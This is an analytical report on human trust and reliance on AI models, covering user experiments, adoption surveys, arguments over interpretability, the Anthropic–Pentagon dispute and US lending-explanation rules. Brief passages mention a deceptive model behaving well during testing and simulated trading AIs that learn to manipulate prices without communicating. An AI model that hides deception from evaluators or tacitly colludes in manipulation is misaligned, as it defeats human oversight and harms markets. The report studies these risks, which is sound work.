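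Severity also depends on whether someone checks the model's output before it takes effect. A programmer can review suggested code and discard it if it is bad, but an agent that issues refunds on its own pays them before anyone checks. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable working alone. Their argument assumes that the reviewer will notice the mistakes, but people can misjudge how confident a model is.

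## Trust, reliance and what explanations do to users

Most people who use a model decide answer by answer how far to believe it, because checking every answer would save them little time and checking none would let mistakes through. Developers add explanations, sources and statements of confidence partly to help with that decision. In experiments, these additions have often changed how much people believed a model without making them much better at telling its good answers from its bad ones.

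### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude. A person trusts a machine if they expect it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and a failure could hurt them. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving an autopilot engaged or pasting a model's summary into a patient's notes. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a clerk may use a machine they distrust because their employer insists on it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. A model is trustworthy for a task if it performs the task well enough to justify relying on it.

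People can go wrong by relying on bad output or ignoring good output, and Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not notice that an automated navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions for staff at a benefits office and gets 80 right. The office then redesigns the screen to make the model look more authoritative, but the answers stay the same.

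| | Staff act on the answer | Staff reject the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right answers | 70 before, 78 after | 10 before, 2 after |
| 20 wrong answers | 5 before, 18 after | 15 before, 2 after |

Staff now act on 96 answers instead of 75, so a survey would probably record a rise in trust. But they handle 80 answers correctly (78 + 2), down from 85 (70 + 15). If acting on a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the total harm roughly triples, from 60 units to 182.

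A more accurate model would change the result. If 98 answers were right and the staff kept the same habits, they would handle about 96 correctly after the redesign, compared with 87 before it, although the cautious staff would still do slightly better with errors weighted ten to one. Reliance is appropriate when people act on right answers and reject wrong ones, so a useful feature has to increase reliance on right answers and reduce it on wrong ones. Lee and See say trust has "resolution" when it rises and falls with what the machine can do.

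### What earlier experiments found

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the common expectation that seeing how a model works helps users catch its errors. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula that multiplied each feature by a fixed number and added the results. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone received the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

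Participants who saw a version with only two features got better at guessing the formula's predictions. They did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The formula overpriced the last apartment in the test, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see that number corrected the price less than people who could not.

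The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the odd layout nearly eliminated the difference between the groups. The researchers think the extra detail had distracted people from the unusual cases.

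A second influential study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2020), tested explanations of individual recommendations. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the model was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that each could correct the other. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model 84 per cent. People who saw the model's recommendation and its confidence reached 89 per cent, and those for whom the model also highlighted the words behind its recommendation reached 88 per cent.

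The average hid two opposite effects, as explanations tended to improve people's decisions when the model was right and worsen them when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception. Explaining a wrong recommendation there raised accuracy by about 5 per cent compared with showing only the model's confidence. Most of the model's mistakes on those reviews were easy for people to spot, and participants may have learned from them to be wary. This suggests that explanations do the least harm when people can recognise the model's mistakes without them.

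*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* also lists earlier studies in which people rejected good advice. In one, participants working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. With a model's help they reached 75 per cent, but the model alone scored 87 per cent. Adding a human reviewer can therefore make a system less accurate, even when the model helps the reviewer.

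### Fluent answers and overconfident readers

Researchers had to write the law test's explanations by hand because no automatic method could produce reasonable ones. Language models now supply an explanation with almost every answer. These explanations give reasons to believe the answer is correct rather than describe how the model reached it.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge whether a language model's answers are right. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They also recorded the probability each model assigned to its own answer, which users do not see. On a measure of how well right answers were separated from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, the models' internal probabilities scored between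 0.75 and 0.78. People reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59, so most of the useful information in those probabilities about which answers were doubtful did not reach them.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Across all three models, discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a negligible difference. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations were about 115 words and the short ones 34.

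Participants also overrated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, but the design probably exaggerates this. The team deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. Someone used to a chatbot that usually answers correctly would overrate it on such a set. The models are also several generations old. The finding about discrimination between right and wrong answers is more reliable, because it does not depend on how often the model is right.

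### Sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of explanations from that of sources. They gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither. The last column below is calculated from the published scores.

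| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% |

Explanations made participants more likely to agree with Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Participants who saw only an explanation agreed with Theta more often than those who saw only sources, and they got more questions wrong. Participants agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong.

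Readers agreed with 70 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 per cent when it did not. One such explanation answered "yes" to whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. A developer who trains a model to write smoother explanations without making it more accurate could therefore remove one of the few warnings that readers notice.

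Sources helped, but under favourable conditions, since the team had confirmed that every source was real and relevant. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but opened none.

Links can also raise trust when they are broken or invented. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-written search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Adding references increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, whether or not the links were valid. The two studies are compatible because readers who do not click respond to the presence of a link, and only those who click can find out whether it supports the claim.

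In everyday conversations, chatbots have often given users no links to follow. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies, mostly from people who had shared or donated their conversations. Among exchanges that contained a claim a user could check, 31.9 per cent of the answers appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33 per cent included a web address. Users asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7 per cent of the time. The saved records may lack some links that users saw on screen, and they do not show whether anyone checked elsewhere. The conversations end in October 2025, so newer products may include links more often.

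### Visible reasoning and expressions of doubt

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and products often show users a summary of these steps. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested how seeing a model's reasoning affects people who know something the model does not. Their 752 participants played hiring managers. In the second half of the experiment, participants could see each candidate's score for personality fit, which strongly affected the correct decision. The researchers told them explicitly that the model could not see this score.

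In that half, participants who saw no reasoning agreed with the model 77.3 per cent of the time, while those who saw reasoning agreed about 81.5 per cent of the time, whether it was brief or long. The extra information improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 for those who saw brief reasoning and 15.0 for those who saw long reasoning. Everyone had made an independent decision before seeing the model's advice. Doing so seemed to help with the apartment prices but did not remove the effect here.

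The loss is real but small, and part of it may come from how the team calculated the gain, as the difference between the two halves of the experiment. Participants who saw the reasoning were already slightly more accurate in the first half, when they had no private information, so they had less room to improve. The task was also artificial, with a formula determining the right answer. An experienced recruiter might defer to the model less, or might defer more if its reasoning used recruiting jargon.

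Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested a remedy for false trust. They gave school-leavers difficult science and mathematics problems with a model's answers, half of which were wrong, and asked which answers were correct. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against the answer.

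The paper's figures do not support the sharp contrast it draws between two-sided arguments, which it concludes help people, and reasoning and one-sided arguments, which it concludes persuade people without informing them. Participants judged 53.8 per cent of answers correctly when they saw the answer alone, and 60.4 per cent with either the full reasoning or two-sided arguments. The answers they accepted were most often wrong when they saw no explanation (47.3 per cent, against 41.9 per cent with full reasoning and 40.9 per cent with two-sided arguments). Each condition had only 25 people, who judged eight answers each, so gaps of this size could easily be chance. Two-sided arguments are a sensible idea but need a larger trial. They led people to accept fewer answers than full reasoning did, which would suit a task where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a correct one.

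A model's answers can also express uncertainty in words. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedged wording lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, but did not make them more accurate. Li and Aral found that using coloured highlighting to show a model's confidence reduced trust, even where that confidence was high. Perhaps the colours reminded readers that the answer might be wrong.

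Hedging helps users more when it matches the model's actual chance of being right. Steyvers and colleagues selected from their existing ratings only those where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, so that "I am not sure" appeared on doubtful answers. In this subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did not answer more questions correctly, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not supply a better one. A hospital that displays a model's uncertainty therefore needs someone who can resolve it. It also needs a model whose stated confidence reflects its accuracy, and in the Princeton tests most agents' stated confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had succeeded.

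### Does distrust keep people from using AI?

Lower trust in generative AI evidently did not stop most of the American adults whom Li and Aral surveyed in 2024 from using it. Of those adults, 85 per cent had used generative AI, and 63 per cent of those users had searched for information with it. Yet participants trusted the same text less when the researchers presented it as AI-generated than when they presented it as ordinary search results.

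Frequent users trusted AI search more than others did, and those who trusted it more also clicked more and spent less time evaluating the results. These findings do not show whether trust or frequent use comes first. Trust may lead people to use a tool more often, or people may come to trust a tool that has served them well.

Users may trust a model less and still rely on it as much. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a program that showed the evidence for each claim in a model's answers about research papers. The 26 participants reported trusting the model less than when they used a plain version, but there was no significant change in how much they relied on it. A study this small could have missed a modest change. Several participants edited the model's text very little when they were under time pressure.

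Surveys of trust are a poor guide to whether users rely on a model appropriately. An employer could learn more by inserting known errors into a sample of the model's outputs, then counting how many errors staff catch and how many correct outputs they reject.

### Admitting to the use of AI

"Transparency" can refer to two practices that affect trust differently: a developer revealing how its system works or how often it fails, and a person disclosing that they used AI to write a report or mark an essay. Schilke and Reimann (2025) studied the second and found that people who disclose their use of AI lose some of other people's trust.

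Li and Aral found a similar effect when they compared AI with ordinary search, since the label alone lowered trust in identical text. A reader who cannot check a text may reasonably take its origin into account. But the loss of trust gives employees a reason to hide their use of AI, and an employer who relies on voluntary disclosure may not know which of its documents a model wrote. The finding is not an argument against developers publishing their test results or known faults, because these give a deployer evidence about the system, whereas "I used AI" gives a reader almost no evidence about whether the report is correct.

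### What professional users ask to see

*So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 employees of one large technology company who had built systems in which several agents work together. The employees wanted different things depending on their role. Those who build and repair the systems wanted to see what each agent knew when it made a decision, and a log they could search after a failure. For ordinary users, they recommended a plain statement of what the system cannot do, which one participant said products very rarely include.

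For *From keywords to semantics*, Halstead, Green and colleagues (2025) held focus groups to ask 27 people who use or manage research data what they would need from a language model that searched for datasets. One of their most common requests was a direct link to the data, so that they could confirm it existed. They also wanted the model's version number, its limitations and a confidence score. Many said they would double-check whatever it found, and some would use it only to confirm results from other tools. Participants were nevertheless happy to recommend Google, which the researchers note has similar biases.

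Both samples are small, and neither represents the nurses, loan officers or case workers who would use a model they had neither chosen nor built. The focus groups were also imagining a product that did not yet exist. Most of the requests are modest. A link, a version number, a list of limits and a log all help someone check a result or trace a failure without explaining what happens inside the network. Among the practical requests, only the confidence score is more demanding, because it would mislead the people who asked for it if it did not track accuracy.

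One of the builders Naik and colleagues interviewed said that transparency matters for long-term trust, but that organisations considering an AI system first want to know that it works. In the builder's account, they begin to ask how it works once they depend on it.

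## The argument that a system must be understood before it is used

In April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that AI systems are "simply not used in many applications", such as high-stakes finance and safety-critical work, because they are opaque. He reasoned that developers cannot fully set limits on how the systems behave, and that even a few mistakes in such work could do great harm. He gave no figures for this claim and had a commercial interest in it, since he also wrote that Anthropic would try to profit from interpretability in industries that put a high value on explanations.

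People who call understanding a precondition for adoption may mean that organisations will not adopt a system without it, that the law forbids them to, or that they should not. One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, a hospital may adopt a tool that it should have refused, and a law may forbid a tool that would have saved lives. Surveys can test only the first claim, which is about what organisations do.

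### Do organisations wait until they understand a model?

In the United States, 19.8 per cent of all businesses and 33.9 per cent of those in finance and insurance were using AI in early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports a rate of 50 to 60 per cent a few months earlier among very large firms in finance, information and professional services. In the European Union, 20 per cent of firms with at least ten staff used AI in 2025, up from 8 per cent in 2023. AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026) puts the figure at 55 per cent for large firms and 17 per cent for small ones.

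These figures are little evidence for or against Amodei's claim, which concerned particular uses. A bank can use a language model to draft advertisements without using it to decide on loans. The leading uses of generative AI among American workers were writing, analysing documents and searching for information.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate finance in the UK, published a survey of 196 firms in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of those firms used AI. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80 per cent had deployed agents, but only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. By comparison, 46 per cent let agents act within predefined rules, and 22 per cent had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions. No more than 9 per cent expected to use agents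 within a year for sensitive work such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report based on a *Financial Times* story.

So Amodei was roughly right about final authority, at least in British finance, but wrong if he meant that firms keep systems they do not understand out of important work. Outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the systems that firms classed as highly material, or those on which a great deal depends. Only 24 per cent of firms claimed in-depth knowledge of suppliers' systems, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' own safety assurances, as 凤凰网 reports. Some of these systems will be older and simpler than language models, though generative AI made up 56 per cent of all the systems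 firms reported.

### Why non-users say they do not use AI

If opacity kept organisations from adopting AI, non-users should cite it when asked why. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asked firms that had considered AI why they did not use it. 70.3 per cent cited a lack of expertise, 53.6 per cent unclear legal consequences, 52.7 per cent privacy and 38.4 per cent cost. Only 17.8 per cent thought AI was not useful to them.

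*Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian chamber of commerce, shows that these percentages describe only firms that considered AI and rejected it. Those firms make up 11.1 per cent of the firms surveyed, and the survey excludes the financial sector. About seven in ten firms had neither used nor considered AI, and they gave no reasons. Markeviciute (2026) overlooks this in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*. She reports that only about 2 per cent of medium and large companies call AI useless and concludes that most see its value, but her percentages are shares of all companies, including the many that never considered using it.

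Eurostat's list of reasons also covers ethics, poor data and incompatible equipment. It has no option for opacity or unreliability, so a firm that rejected a chatbot for inventing refund rules would have had to choose another reason, perhaps legal uncertainty. The survey therefore shows that other obstacles are common, but not that opacity is unimportant.

US firms that do not plan to use AI most often say that they do not need it. About 63 per cent of such firms in North Carolina told a Census survey that AI did not apply to their business, the Independent Tribune reports. An earlier round of the survey did include a reason close to unreliability, that AI was not yet mature enough, and 5.7 per cent of New Hampshire firms without plans to use AI chose it, according to the local news site Manchester Ink Link.

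In the Bank of England's 2024 survey of 118 British financial firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 54 per cent rated transparency and explainability a medium or large constraint on their use of AI. The Bank named safety, security and robustness as the greatest constraint outside regulation, but skills ranked higher in its published percentages.

| Who answered | Most common answer | Nearest answer to opacity or unreliability |
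|---|---|---|
| EU firms that considered AI but do not use it, 2025 | Lack of expertise, 70% | Not on the list |
| New Hampshire firms with no plans to use AI, earlier Census round | Not applicable, 86% | Technology not mature, 6% |
| UK financial firms, 2024 (medium or large constraint) | Lack of skills, 57% | Transparency and explainability, 54%; safety, security and robustness, 51% |
| UK financial firms on suppliers' AI, 2026 | Security and resilience, 40% | Limited transparency, 34% |

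The contrast comes partly from the questionnaires, because people seldom name a reason that isn't listed, and partly from differences among the respondents. A roofing company that sees no use for a language model has no reason to worry about how one works. Opacity becomes a common complaint among firms that already use AI and answer to regulators, though at least as many of these firms are concerned about skills and security.

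### What the law forbids

Amodei gave mortgage lending as an example of a legal barrier, since lenders must be able to explain their decisions. That duty concerns the reasons for an individual decision, so a lender might meet it without understanding the whole network.

Elsewhere in finance, the law seems to slow adoption more than prevent it. The Bank of England (2026) summarised three discussions it held with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants liked the existing British rules on managing model risk, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. They complained that data protection assessments delayed projects and that rules differ between countries. They also said that firms' own risk departments were cautious, partly because they wanted to be able to prove compliance. A firm can therefore hold back because of the law even when its plans are legal.

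### The argument in four premises

Whether organisations ought to wait is a separate matter, and the case for waiting can be set out like this:

1. An organisation should use a system where mistakes are costly only if it has good grounds to believe that errors will be rare and limited in harm.
2. Testing a language model from outside cannot provide such grounds.
3. Understanding how the model works inside can.
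4. Nobody has that understanding yet.

Therefore, organisations should keep language models out of such work for now.

Even if all four premises are true, the argument wrongly assumes that testing and understanding are the only possible grounds for using a system. Harm can also be limited by something outside the model. Suppose an airline lets an agent issue refunds of up to £50, and ordinary software blocks any refund that is larger or would take the day's total above £5,000. However opaque the agent is, it cannot lose the airline more than £5,000 a day in refunds. The British firms whose agents act only within predefined rules are presumably relying on something similar. This works where software can measure the harm and stop it in time. It does not work for advice on a drug dose, because software cannot limit the harm if a tired doctor believes bad advice and acts on it.

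### Should machines meet a higher standard than people?

The plausible premise that high-stakes work requires good grounds also applies to work done by people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics often demand more of algorithms than of people. No judge can describe what happened in their brain when they passed sentence, and the reasons people give for their decisions are sometimes constructed afterwards. Society still accepts explanations based on what a person believed and wanted. Zerilli and colleagues think similar explanations should usually be enough for an algorithm.

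In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) argue for a double standard under which people need more transparency from an algorithm than from a human in some situations, including automated transport. A driver who misses a stop sign and blames the low sun has given an explanation that other drivers can use. If a car's software misses the sign because of a few stickers, engineers can't use an account of what the car "believed" to predict which other signs it will miss.

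Another reason to hold a model to a higher standard than a person is that many firms can use copies of the same model. A loan officer's blind spot harms that officer's customers, while a flaw in a widely used model can simultaneously affect every bank that bought it. In the British survey, the three largest providers accounted for 79 per cent of firms' reported relationships for cloud services and computing power, and a faulty update from one supplier could affect several firms at once.

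These replies justify asking for stronger evidence about machines, but not ignoring how badly people do the same work. Suppose staff make an ordinary mistake in 5 per cent of cases and a model does so in 1 per cent, but only the model sometimes causes a disaster 1,000 times as harmful. If an ordinary mistake counts as one unit of harm, staff cause an average of 0.05 units per case and the model causes 0.01 + 1,000p, where p is the chance of a disaster. The model does less harm if p is below 0.00004, or one in 25,000. If the organisation can show that p is below this threshold, refusing the model causes more harm than using it. Without that evidence, the lower rate of ordinary mistakes does not establish that the model is less harmful overall. A trial of a few hundred cases would reveal the improvement in ordinary mistakes but almost certainly miss the disasters.

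### Can evidence from outside be enough?

Amodei defends the second premise for one kind of failure, deception. Developers look for deception by interacting with models, but a deceptive model might behave well during testing. Amodei compares such testing to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The comparison is fair for deception but much less so for ordinary error, because a model that misreads the columns of a table is likely to misread them during testing too.

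The best-known objection comes from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that lithium's effect on mood is still poorly explained. Doctors had good grounds for using both drugs because they could observe their effects on patients. London concludes that regulators should ask for careful evidence that a system is accurate in the use its makers propose, and should not insist on explanations at the expense of accuracy.

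Durán and Jongsma argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) that a doctor can be justified in believing a result because a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the process. The evidence of reliability comes from checks on the program, tests under altered conditions, the program's record of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. They do not think a reliable result is enough to justify treating a patient, because the doctor still has to decide what would be good for that patient.

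This is hard to apply to language models because it is unclear what counts as "the process". Aspirin contains the same chemical from year to year, and a trial tests it for a named condition at a stated dose. A hospital's language model may face new kinds of questions every hour, and the filters around it may change. GPT-5 was far better at rejecting invented microbe names than at avoiding false answers to obscure factual questions, so a single figure for its overall reliability is not useful. London's demand for evidence about a particular use can still be met for a narrow task on a fixed version of a model, but it is much harder to meet for a general assistant.

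Testing one system at a time can also miss what several do together. 凤凰网 describes research at the Wharton School that simulated AI programs trading with one another. The programs could come to manipulate prices without communicating, just by responding repeatedly to each other's trades. A bank that tested only its own program would have no reason to expect this. Even if the bank fully understood the program's internals, it might not foresee the manipulation, because the result depends on everyone else's programs.

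Many practitioners have sided with London. Several of the banks and insurers that met the Bank of England said that the traditional emphasis on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs was no longer tenable for complex AI. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails. Their view partly reflects what they are able to do, and people tend to find good reasons for standards they can meet. A firm that gives up on understanding a model needs to monitor it to have grounds for relying on it, but their practice falls short of this. DIGIT reports that 94 per cent of firms in the 2026 survey had policies or standards for AI, but only about half reported continuous monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

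### Does understanding prevent errors?

A plausible understanding can make things worse. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. The mechanism seemed clear, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. Echt and colleagues (1991) then reported a trial in which 63 of 755 patients taking either of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. London warns more generally that theories about causes in medicine are often incomplete or wrong, and that confidence in them can delay the trial that would expose the mistake.

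A defender of the third premise can reply that the doctors had only a theory, which falls short of understanding. Someone who understands a system can work out what it will do in cases nobody has tried. Anyone who read how much the apartment-pricing formula added for each bathroom could tell, without testing it, that it would overprice a small flat with several bathrooms. No finite set of tests gives the same assurance about every flat. But seeing the amount added per bathroom did not by itself help people catch the error, so someone also has to notice what that amount implies.

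That formula had only a handful of numbers, but any understanding of a language model available soon will probably be partial. It is hard to tell a partial understanding from a mistaken one without testing its predictions, so an organisation would need tests to know how far to trust the understanding that was supposed to replace them. The third premise is true of a complete and correct account of a model, but much less certain for the account an adopter is likely to get.

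### Is there a readable alternative?

Few people dispute the last premise for language models. In 2024, 34 per cent of firms told the Bank of England that they had "complete understanding" of the AI they used, but this is believable only if they had simpler systems or used the word loosely. Amodei said that he would bet on a dependable "MRI for AI", a scan that finds most kinds of fault in a model, within five to ten years. On that forecast, "for now" means until between 2030 and 2035, which is a long time to delay using AI to detect cancer.

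Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that organisations often need neither delay adoption nor accept an opaque system. Her *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) disputes the belief that accuracy requires complexity. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A program that searches for short lists of rules produced one that predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant could check its prediction in a minute.

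Rudin's claim is about data that come as meaningful quantities, such as age or number of arrests. As recently as 2024, much of the AI in finance used data of this kind. In a Bank of England survey that year, models that combine many small decision trees, typically applied to tables of data, were the most common type, at 32 per cent of uses. Only 17 per cent of uses involved foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. A bank with a table of incomes and repayments should at least try a readable model before it buys an opaque one.

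Language tasks are harder because the input is not a set of meaningful quantities. Whether a word in a patient's letter matters can depend on a sentence two pages earlier. The output is also open-ended, and a list of three rules can choose between two answers but cannot summarise the letter. Rudin's advice can still apply to part of the job. A language model could extract a loan applicant's income and debts from a stack of documents, a clerk could compare those figures with the originals, and the lender could use a readable formula to decide. The opaque step then produces something a person can check. A lender that has the model decide from the whole stack loses that check and may gain very little.

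### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought in court over Claude, a language model that each considered risky for a different reason. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or tamper with government systems.

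In a statement that February, Amodei said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to run them. This is the first premise of the argument for waiting, applied to a use where mistakes are especially grave. It does not depend on whether a model must be understood. If tests could show that such a weapon almost never chose the wrong target, Amodei's stated objection would no longer hold, even if no one could interpret the network.

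The government's argument was about the supplier. According to a November 2026 note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A military that depends on Claude cannot easily tell what the developer has trained it to refuse, or whether the next update will change that. This too is a complaint about opacity, but understanding the model's internals would resolve only part of it. The Pentagon could remove the risk of unwanted updates by running a fixed copy on its own computers. It would still have to trust that nobody had trained a hidden refusal into that copy, and a reliable way to inspect the model's internals would help it check.

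The majority's reasoning is difficult to confine to one company, because every developer that trains a closed model can influence that model, including developers the Pentagon might buy from instead. Anthropic differed from the others in having said openly which uses it opposed. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case, The Next Web reported that month. In mid-November the ruling against the company still stood.

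The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about who may rule out giving Claude control of weapons. It does not show that the Pentagon was about to do so. Anthropic knows more about how its models fail, while the Pentagon knows more about where it would use them and is responsible for the result. Neither can check most of what the other knows. People near the target have the most to lose from an error, but they have no part in the decision.

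## Explaining a single decision

Someone who has been refused a loan usually wants to know why they were refused and whether anything they could do would change the decision, rather than how the lender's model works in general. An explanation is an account of why a system gave one particular output. It is faithful if it describes what actually produced that output, rather than merely sounding plausible.

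### What an American lender must tell a refused applicant

Congress gave refused borrowers a right to reasons in 1976, when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender's reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either give its reasons or explain how to get them.

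Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on this rule, the reasons must describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of a car was a principal reason for refusing a car loan, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repayment. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. It can also give any number of reasons, although according to the commentary more than four are unlikely to help.

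Lenders that score applications by adding up points can select their reasons in more than one way. The commentary accepts a comparison with applicants who only just passed, and also a comparison with all applicants. In either case, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. Suppose the pass mark is 68 and an applicant scores 45:

| | Payment record | Card use | Length of credit history | Total |
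|---|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 20 | 10 | 15 | 45 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 35 | 15 | 20 | 70 |
| Average of all applicants | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 |

The applicant lost the most points on payment record (15) when compared with those who only just passed, but on card use (25) when compared with everyone. Both methods are lawful. A lender that listed all three factors would give the same list under either method, but if it gave only one reason, its choice of method could change which problem the applicant tried to fix.

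The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) bars lenders from using complex algorithms if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. This is about as close as American law comes to making understanding a condition of use, though lenders need to understand only the reasons for each refusal, not the whole model.

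The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. Bowen, Schumann and Ashton (2025), in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, report that the agency called the withdrawal "not final" and said it was reducing its enforcement work. They advised financial institutions not to change their compliance efforts until the agency had finished its review. That advice was sensible because the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circular only interpreted.

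The CFPB has since amended other parts of Regulation B. The Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) reports that the changes concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. Disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral, and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes that the amended rule expressly eliminated this test from 21 July 2026. Letters to individual applicants cannot replace this test. If a thousand people each received a truthful letter citing length of residence, none of them could tell from it that the factor excludes one ethnic group far more often than another.

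### What bank supervisors ask about explanations

Bank supervisors also publish guidance on how banks should manage their models. On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing its 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers how banks develop, test, monitor and govern models that turn data into quantitative estimates, including models they buy from suppliers. A statistical credit score is one such model. The agencies excluded generative AI and agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance does not cover a language model that reads loan applications.

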